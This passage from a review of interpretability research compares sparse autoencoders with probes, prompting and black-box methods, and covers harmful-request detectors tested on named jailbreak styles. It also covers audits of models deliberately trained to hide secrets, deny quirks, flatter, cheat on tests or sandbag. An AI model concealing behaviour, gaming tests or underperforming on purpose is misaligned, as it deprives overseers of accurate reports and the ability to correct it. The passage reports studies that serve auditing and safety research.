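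Steering has caught up with prompting mainly on concepts the method was trained on. HyperSteer did so on both Gemma 2 models, and PrOSV did so on Qwen 2.5 32B. Prompting kept a clear lead over RePS on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and over HyperSteer on concepts it had not trained on. SAEs remain further behind. Even the filtered SAE entries of Arad and colleagues, which a different judge scored on fewer concepts, reached only about half of the prompting score on Gemma 2 9B.

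## Detecting concepts in new text: probes, dictionaries and shifted data

A direction that fails to make a model write about baseball may still be useful for detecting baseball in a text. To detect a concept, a researcher runs the model on a passage without editing its activations, then uses them to compute how strongly the concept is present. SAEs should have an advantage here because each dictionary entry is supposed to respond to one concept.

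### How AxBench scores detection

Wu and colleagues tested detection on about 72 new texts per concept, using the same concepts and training examples as for steering. Each method scores every token, for example by taking the dot product of the token's activation with the method's direction, and the benchmark combines these scores into one per text. The paper describes the combined score as the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another.

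The main measure is AUROC, which MIB uses to compare edges. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1. The text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Some of the test texts without the concept are ordinary replies, as in training. Others are hard negatives, which appear only in the test and use a related word in another sense. For a concept such as river banks, a hard negative could be a reply about a bank that lends money. GPT-4o mini wrote the hard negatives by listing phrases related to the concept, keeping those with several meanings and using one in a different sense. Since GPT-4o mini also wrote the texts that contain the concept, a detector that only recognises the model's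 style will fail on the hard negatives.

The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer, with F1 in its ordinary, uncalibrated form.

| Method | AUROC | F1, half the texts positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
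| SAE-A (entry chosen on training data) | 0.917 | – | – |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| SAE (entry with the matching description) | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The top three methods do not differ significantly in AUROC. In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini rates the presence of the concept in the text as 0, 1 or 2, without access to activations.

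### Wrong labels and telltale words

Most of the gap between the SAE and difference-in-means came from the SAE's labels. SAE-A, which chooses entries using the training examples, closed 90% of it. For most concepts, the dictionary evidently contained a good detector that the published description did not identify. Choosing entries this way had not helped in the steering test. SAE-A also needs labelled examples, and with the same examples difference-in-means did slightly better without a dictionary.

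The bag-of-words baseline counts how often each word occurs in a text and trains a logistic regression on the counts. It doesn't use the language model, yet its AUROC was only 0.003 below that of SAE-A and 0.028 below the best score. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text written by a language model. For instance, GPT-4o mini may repeat words like "lease" and "tenant" when it writes about rental services. The hard negatives did not prevent this, perhaps because they share one word with the concept rather than its whole vocabulary. A high AUROC on this data is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

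Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it. Suppose a detector finds 30 of 36 positive texts and wrongly flags 1% of the negative ones. With 36 negative texts, it raises almost no false alarms, and its F1 is about 0.91. With 3,636 negative texts, it raises about 36 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 60 / (60 + 36 + 6) = 0.59.

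This test separated the methods much better. The F1 of word counts fell from 0.89 to 0.53, while that of difference-in-means fell only from 0.92 to 0.75, so the activations contain information about the concepts beyond which words appear in the text. Prompting fell to 0.48, possibly because the judge gives only three grades, so its threshold cannot be stricter than 2. The SAE fell to 0.28, although one might expect a rarely active entry to raise few false alarms. Its F1 of 0.74 on the balanced data was already poor, since labelling every text positive would give 0.67.

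### SAE probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) selects SAE entries using training data throughout, without using their labels. It also avoids relying on synthetic text, and most of its 113 yes-or-no classification tasks come from existing datasets. Some tasks involve simple facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are harder, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another.

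They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation at the last token of layer 20. Five kinds of ordinary classifier used this activation directly: logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To build an SAE probe, they passed the activation through a Gemma Scope SAE and calculated for each entry i

dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positive texts − mean of zᵢ over negative texts|

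They kept the k entries with the largest dᵢ and trained a logistic regression on them. They used k = 16 and k = 128, and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million entries.

An SAE probe could be useful without being the best method on average, if it won on some tasks and researchers could tell in advance which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two toolkits, one with only the ordinary classifiers and one that also contained the SAE probes. From each toolkit, they picked the classifier with the best AUROC on validation data and reported its test AUROC. For example, if logistic regression scored 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.86, they would pick the SAE probe from the larger toolkit, and the reported AUROC would be 0.02 lower than without SAE probes.

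Choosing methods by test score instead would hide such losses, because a larger toolkit could then never score worse than a smaller one it contains. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. The advantage disappeared once they had to choose the best method using validation data.

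They tried to create conditions in which SAEs would help. A classifier that can use thousands of numbers may pick up accidental patterns when examples are few or unreliable, and restricting it to a few meaningful entries might prevent this.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | two toolkits | picked on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC slightly lower |
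| Scarce data | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples | two toolkits | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | two toolkits | no meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 levels, up to 50% of labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, 300 test examples each | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

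The last two comparisons test the methods directly because the toolkit procedure needs trustworthy validation data. Noisy labels would make its choice unreliable, and results on unshifted validation examples are a poor guide to performance on shifted test examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues selected SAE probes from the larger toolkit for up to 40 datasets in the difficult conditions, partly because they broke ties in validation score in favour of these probes. Such ties are common with only a handful of examples, because many classifiers get a perfect score.

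Adding several SAE probes at once hurts the SAEs, because it gives the toolkit more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to include, which slightly helps the SAEs. Neither choice explains the outcome, because SAE probes also had lower average scores than the ordinary classifiers when the two were compared directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, they again found no advantage for SAE probes with plentiful, scarce, imbalanced or noisy data, but they did not repeat the test with shifted data.

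### Reading more than the last token

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They used each entry's highest value across all tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest values, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the ordinary classifiers rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

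But now only the SAE probes could use the whole text. To give the ordinary probes the same opportunity, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention probe with two vectors, q and v. Its score is

score = sum over tokens t of aₜ (hₜ · v), where a = softmax(h₁ · q, h₂ · q, …)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v measures the concept at that token. On a task about whether a place is in Manhattan, this probe had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.780 for logistic regression on the last token. When SAE probes and the other probes could each use either the last token or the whole text, SAE probes did better on only 8.7% of the datasets.

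These percentages are based on few cases. The paper's text describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baseline reduced the wins from 9 to 4.

### Shortcuts in the datasets

Real datasets also contain shortcuts. On a task of distinguishing human-written texts from ChatGPT's, a single SAE entry had an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. On three tasks about news topics, an entry that seems to track text length scored about 0.99.

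The SAE entries made the punctuation problem easy to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues later found it without an SAE, by running the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

An entry for ungrammatical text also seemed to classify many mislabelled sentences correctly in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted the dataset's label in 25% of cases. On test sentences where the vote and the label differed, the entry agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Over all test sentences, however, the two had about the same accuracy, so the entry must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

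### Living rooms in French

For the shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of three datasets, altered names or substituted cartoon characters in three others, and used existing, more extreme versions of the last two. The training data stayed the same.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE entry described as responding to living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on new English texts but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the entry responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one, which showed that it detected an English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

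They also tested whether the SAE probes failed because they relied on irrelevant entries. For three of the tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight entries by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. The gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. The descriptions also did not reliably predict which entries would transfer. An entry for laboratory equipment, which o1 had ranked last for living rooms, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65.

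### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind centred their test on shifted data. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including disguised ones. They expected a probe on a few SAE entries to capture the essential concepts, and a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, to learn superficial patterns that would fail on other data.

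The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The shifted test set instead used AdvBench for harmful requests, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound toxic, and an internal set of chats. Entire types of disguise were also withheld from training.

| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, which leave a request harmful but hide it | "AIM" prompt, role play, "cocky genius" persona, string of adversarial text | "evil confidant" persona, "Pliny" prompt |
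| Changes that make a harmful-looking request harmless | count the words; ignore this instruction | repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

The changes in the second row keep the harmful wording, so a detector that reacts only to dangerous words will raise a false alarm. Smith and colleagues probed layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

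A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE entry could match it, even on the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 entries could fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. However, because the dense probe was almost perfect, an SAE probe could at best tie with it. The task could therefore show that SAEs lose useful information, but not that they offer an advantage when dense probes struggle.

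They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activation on unshifted test data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. Because this probe could use the whole reconstruction, the loss cannot come from choosing too few entries. It comes from information the SAE discarded, which mattered much more on the shifted data.

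SAEs did help prepare the data. In an early version, only Alpaca contained questions, so an entry that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two training sets. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before they compared the methods. This cleaning may explain some of the dense probe's success, though the researchers think they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

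After these experiments, the team decided to stop prioritising fundamental SAE research for the time being. Smith and colleagues considered their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, AxBench on steering, and a study on removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They planned to turn to other topics, including comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour. They also think linear probes could monitor current models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

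### Were the SAEs to blame, or the tests?

These results may reflect poor SAEs rather than a flaw in the approach. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better with plentiful data, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suspected their SAEs were unsuited to conversations because the training data included no replies from the chat model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such replies closed about half the gap between single entries and the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chat data did about as well. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

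Two papers tested newer dictionaries on the 113 tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the training loss and found no gain for probes on one, two or five entries, in a pilot with one pair of SAEs on a small Pythia model. The dictionary in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), whose entries are more consistent across training runs, scored close to the strongest SAEs and sometimes above them. Neither result suggests that either dictionary outperforms ordinary probes.

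A dictionary could also lack an entry for the concept. If so, larger dictionaries should help, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that size hardly mattered between 16,000 and 1 million entries. The reconstruction test by Smith and colleagues is better evidence for a missing entry, since some information about harmful intent was missing from the entire dictionary. A dictionary may also have an entry that is narrower than the concept, as the living-room entry shows.

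The objection to the choice of layer is harder to dismiss. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because ordinary classifiers performed best there on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objects that the model may represent some of the concepts clearly only at other layers. At layer 20, a dense probe could still combine many weakly related features, while an SAE probe is limited to k entries. The commenter proposes adding every method at several layers to both toolkits, which neither study did. A respondent accepts that the design somewhat favours ordinary probes but expects little difference.

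Even a perfect SAE might lose such a comparison if the concept is a mixture of many features. For most of the 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AUROC kept rising as they used more dictionary entries. This would be expected if the concepts were mixtures, but it could also mean that the dictionary splits simple concepts into pieces. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that harmful intent is such a mixture, since its definition depends on the labeller's judgement. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data. If it need not, the results are weaker evidence about whether SAEs reveal the model's own concepts, but the probe would still be the better detector of harmful requests.

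### A shift on which SAE probes did better

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the detector only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones. On real messages, SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data than probes on plain activations did, and they beat attention probes. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes.

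Several differences could explain the result. Goodfire trained its own 32,768-entry SAE on English and Japanese text, and thinks a smaller dictionary is less likely to split a concept into pieces. Its probes classify single tokens rather than whole texts, and real messages may differ from synthetic ones more than the earlier studies' shifted data differed from their training data. Language probably matters too, because the plain activation probes did better on English data alone, at least in a test on synthetic messages. Goodfire had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the evidence comes from a single application. A small fine-tuned language model matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and did better when partial matches counted.

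Linear probes can fail under a shift too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, their directions must overlap. A rule that is linear in the concepts may then not be linear in the activations, so a probe that works on familiar combinations can fail on new ones. SAEs also failed in this setting because they did not recover the underlying concepts, but sparse coding did. Sparse coding searches for the few active entries separately for each input, whereas an SAE estimates them in a single step with its encoder.

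## Finding behaviour that nobody has named in advance

In all the tests described so far, the researcher names a concept or task, and the method has to find it, detect it or make the model produce it. SAEs mostly lost to simpler methods on these tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such tests don't measure what SAEs are good for, which is discovering concepts that nobody has specified.

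### The argument for discovery

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is part of the question, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", or part of the answer, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" They call a concept unknown when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers her question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, she may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

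Classifiers and prompting may work better when the concept is known. But a classifier needs labels for a particular concept and a prompt has to mention one, so somebody must name the concept before either can be used. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a list of thousands of candidates, and the researcher picks those that meet her criterion.

Errors also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A dictionary entry that responds to only half of the headlines expressing surprise would be a poor detector. But it can still give a researcher the idea that surprise predicts clicks, which the researcher can test by labelling all the headlines for surprise by other means.

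This is why classifiers cannot compete with SAEs at discovery. But a language model can also read a few hundred headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common, and whether SAEs do this better has to be tested.

### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Most of the evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by the same five researchers. Their method starts from a set of texts with an outcome attached to each, such as headlines and their clicks:

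1. They turn each text into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. They select the entries that best predict the outcome.
3. They have a language model describe what the texts that activate each selected entry have in common. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that mentioning surprise or shock affects clicks.

They compared this with asking a language model for hypotheses, with topic models (which group words that tend to occur together), and with counts of short word sequences. The most informative comparison is with a baseline that selected dimensions of the embedding directly, without the SAE, because it changes only the first step.

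*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 at least 0.06 higher than the baselines on synthetic data, where the right hypotheses are known. On real data, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. According to Movva and colleagues, it needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models. Peng and colleagues report that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

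These results show that an SAE can provide a good list of the concepts in a collection of texts. However, the outcomes were things in the world, such as clicks or the party of a speaker in Congress, and finding an unknown behaviour of a model is a different task. Tjuatja and Neubig came closer to that task in a study that Peng and colleagues cite. They used SAE entries to compare the outputs of two OLMo 2 models and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

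Peng and colleagues also cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues that used dictionaries slightly different from SAEs to examine how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished a line ending in "grab it", a dictionary entry for "rabbit" was already active, and further experiments confirmed that the model plans the rhyme before it writes the second line. Peng and colleagues mention no attempt to answer the same question with another method, so it is unclear whether the discovery required a dictionary.

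Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, raise this doubt about a newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. They examined four published cases in which researchers had used it to explain a model's behaviour, including, again, rhyme planning. In each case, the language model Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Opus may have read about rhyme planning, but the result suggests that a discovery tool needs to be compared with a baseline that guesses without using the tool.

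### Planting a behaviour to be found

To score a search for unknown behaviour, somebody has to know the answer. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and hide it from the investigator:

1. They train the model to have a secret or an odd behaviour, and to deny it when asked.
2. They check that the model shows the behaviour and seldom admits to it.
3. They give an investigator, either a person or another language model, access to the model and a set of tools.
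4. They compare the investigator's guesses with the planted behaviour.
5. They repeat the search with other tools, and with none, to measure how much each tool helps.

Black-box tools only send text to the model and read what it writes. White-box tools read or edit its activations.

### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, for example to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing the instruction. The third answers as if it knew the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing. The word and gender models are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the instruction model is based on Llama 3.3 70B.

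The investigator was a language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model, the output of one tool, and the kind of secret to look for. That last piece of information makes the task much easier than finding a behaviour of an unknown kind. The investigator had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five came.

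Two of the white-box tools do not need a dictionary. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens that come out on top. The similarity method lists the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the activation. The SAE tool ranks dictionary entries by

score = (mean activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the entry is active. An entry that is active on half of all tokens has its mean activation multiplied by 0.7, and one that is active on one token in 10,000 has it multiplied by 9.2, so the ranking favours rare entries. The investigator received either the descriptions of the top entries or the tokens closest to their directions.

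The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the instruction, where it gives the mean rating. The first number in each cell is for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and the second is for direct questions about the secret.

| Information for the investigator | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
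| Similarity | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| SAE, descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| SAE, tokens | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |
| Best black-box method | – / 7 | – / 97 | – / 98 |

The best black-box method has the model continue a conversation that someone else has partly written. It revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time, far more often than any white-box tool. Cywiński and colleagues tried this method only with direct questions.

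White-box tools are particularly weak on direct questions because a model can refuse to name its secret word without representing the word in its activations. It has to represent the word to give a hint about it, and three of the four white-box tools doubled the success rate when the model gave hints.

The SAE descriptions were the best white-box tool for gender, scoring 17 to 21 points above the logit lens. For the word, the SAE's tokens did no better than the two methods without a dictionary, and for the instruction they did worse than the similarity method. On ordinary requests, the logit lens and the SAE descriptions both lowered the score for the instruction, although Cywiński and colleagues write that the logit lens and SAEs "consistently" helped.

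The control used the same information from the original models, which have no secret. With SAE descriptions from these models, the investigator scored 19% on the word and 50% on the gender, so the earlier improvement came from something the training had added. The 19% is less than half of what the investigator scored with no tool, which shows that irrelevant output can mislead a small model.

The results also depended on how the researchers planted the secret. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This skewed the activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

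Their investigator could not hold its own conversation with the model. They acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the model for several turns, which would leave little need for special tools.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B and didn't tell the investigator what kind of behaviour to look for. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic.

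They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. Each model then received one of two kinds of training not to admit the behaviour. In the milder kind, it imitated replies that reveal nothing. In the stronger kind, called KTO, it also learned from confessions as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give 56 models.

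The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model working as an agent. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the search counted as a success if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This criterion is generous, because the agent didn't have to pick out its best guess. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 searches for each model and condition.

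The agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches using conversation alone. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary replies. Three black-box tools that sample text in unusual formats left the rate almost unchanged, at 34.5% to 35.0%. When a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts for each format and returned all the replies at once, these tools outperformed all the others, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%.

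The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| Planting method | Training against confessing | White-box tools compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
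| Conversations | imitation | 34.4% against 33.5% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out. The average in the table includes steering towards honesty, which was harmful and succeeded only 22.3% of the time, so the other four did somewhat better than that average. But SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

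SAEs did help with one model, which had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. SAE entries for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy, and it identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 searches, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

This example is also not fully independent, because Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models, including this one, to develop their tools. They also chose a filter setting for the SAE tool on those 12, and included them in the reported success rates. All 12 had the milder training against confessing, so this overlap may have contributed a little to the better results of white-box tools on models with that training.

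The comparison was also uneven, which may have hurt SAEs. The SAE tool always returned entries from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the best black-box tools let the agent hint at what the prompts should cover. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations, such as when the user works at Anthropic, may leave no trace in the activations on those 50 prompts. In addition, Goodfire had trained the SAEs for the original Llama model, so they might lack entries for what the later training added.

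### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce good evidence and still not improve an agent's searches. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it by also testing tools without an agent, passing the output straight to a classifier. Tools that did well in that test often did not help the agent.

One reason is that the agent neglected its tools. It never had the model continue a plain text in two thirds of the searches where it could have. Another reason is that the agent was distracted by summaries of 50 suspicious conversations with the target, supplied by an automated auditor called Petri. Agents that read the summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions as usual, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Their success rate was 30.9%, below that of conversation alone.

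The agent may also fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. The SAE tool listed an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which points to the right area, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. This also happens with black-box tools. Petri's summaries described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

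This gap affects the argument for discovery. Peng and colleagues value SAEs because they list candidate concepts, but someone still has to recognise the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as their agent, and they expect that more capable agents may use the tools better.

### Human investigators

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams searched a model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective, and that SAEs helped some of them. Karvonen and colleagues list the exercise among the settings where tools that read activations clearly helped.

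The contrast with AuditBench may mean that people make better use of SAE output than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. It could also come from the choice of model, since only one was tested. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer cannot search again. Later researchers therefore gave the same model to automated agents, which can repeat the search as often as needed.

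*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same problem. In its exercise, a single team examined ten models to find those that deliberately did badly on tests. One team is too few to estimate a detection rate. The researchers also tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models these were, so the promising results from that stage are not evidence that SAEs would have found them.

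### Planted and natural behaviour

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose on its own, because narrow training tends to leave something out of place in the activations. To find the secret word in a model like the one Cywiński and colleagues built, an investigator can look at the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out one that nobody has mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues report that similar strategies work on the model from Anthropic's exercise.

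In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO, the stronger training. On the KTO models, which were the hardest, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than just talking to the model, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind, if any, resembles a future model that hides something without having been deliberately trained to.

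Planting a behaviour in a model can also add others that nobody intended. In the first version of AuditBench, many of the KTO models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to faulty training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Only the planted behaviour counts as a correct answer, so such side effects can mislead an investigator, as can quirks that Llama already had.

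Karvonen and colleagues avoided planting altogether. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour in the replies. For instance, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. An agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with the original parameter names, "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed them a and b. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

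Such experiments provide questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times.

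None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen 3 8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus, and after another model had optimised each tool's instructions overnight. The tools changed some answers, but they misled about as often as they helped. Both the behaviour and the concept that the edit targeted usually appeared in the tools' output, but an explicit statement that one caused the other hardly ever did. For the natural-language autoencoder, such a statement appeared for only 0.6% of the true claims.

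Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with "clear uplift" from such tools on models with planted behaviour. That overstates how much SAEs help, given how little they helped in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is still plausible: the cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so it does not stand out as foreign to the conversation the way a secret word does.

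The test does not refute the argument for discovery, because each claim named a behaviour and its possible cause, and Opus only had to judge whether the two were connected. The test also excluded steering and other interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. The first half of the study challenges the argument more. Karvonen and colleagues found thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested explanations for them for one or two dollars each, by reading replies and editing prompts, without looking at activations. An SAE meant to discover unknown behaviour would have to find something this procedure misses.

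An interpretability tool might help where no edit to the prompt can settle the question, for example when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test but doesn't mention this. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to look for such unspoken recognition in its own models. There is no known answer to check the tool against here, and Karvonen and colleagues regard its failure on simpler questions as a bad sign.

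## Whether the scores can be trusted: noise, ground truth and random baselines

Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so researchers can't check an SAE against a known answer, as they can check an investigator's findings about a behaviour they planted in a model. They instead compare SAEs using proxies, which are scores that should be higher for better SAEs. The usual collection of proxies is *SAEBench* (2025), which includes the version of RAVEL used for several of the SAE scores given earlier.

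### What SAEBench measures

The *SAEBench* team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They scored them on eight metrics:

- Loss recovered: how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means as well as with the original activation, and 0 means as badly as with an activation of zero.
- Automated interpretability: a language model predicts from an entry's description when the entry will be active, as in the study by Wang and colleagues.
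- Sparse probing: a probe predicts a concept from a few entries. The original version has five datasets, and a later one uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.
- RAVEL: the version described earlier, in which a trained mask selects the entries to swap.
- Feature absorption: this metric looks for unexplained gaps in an entry. For example, an entry for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, because other entries have taken those over.
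- Unlearning: the researcher sets entries that respond to biology to negative values, and checks whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at others.
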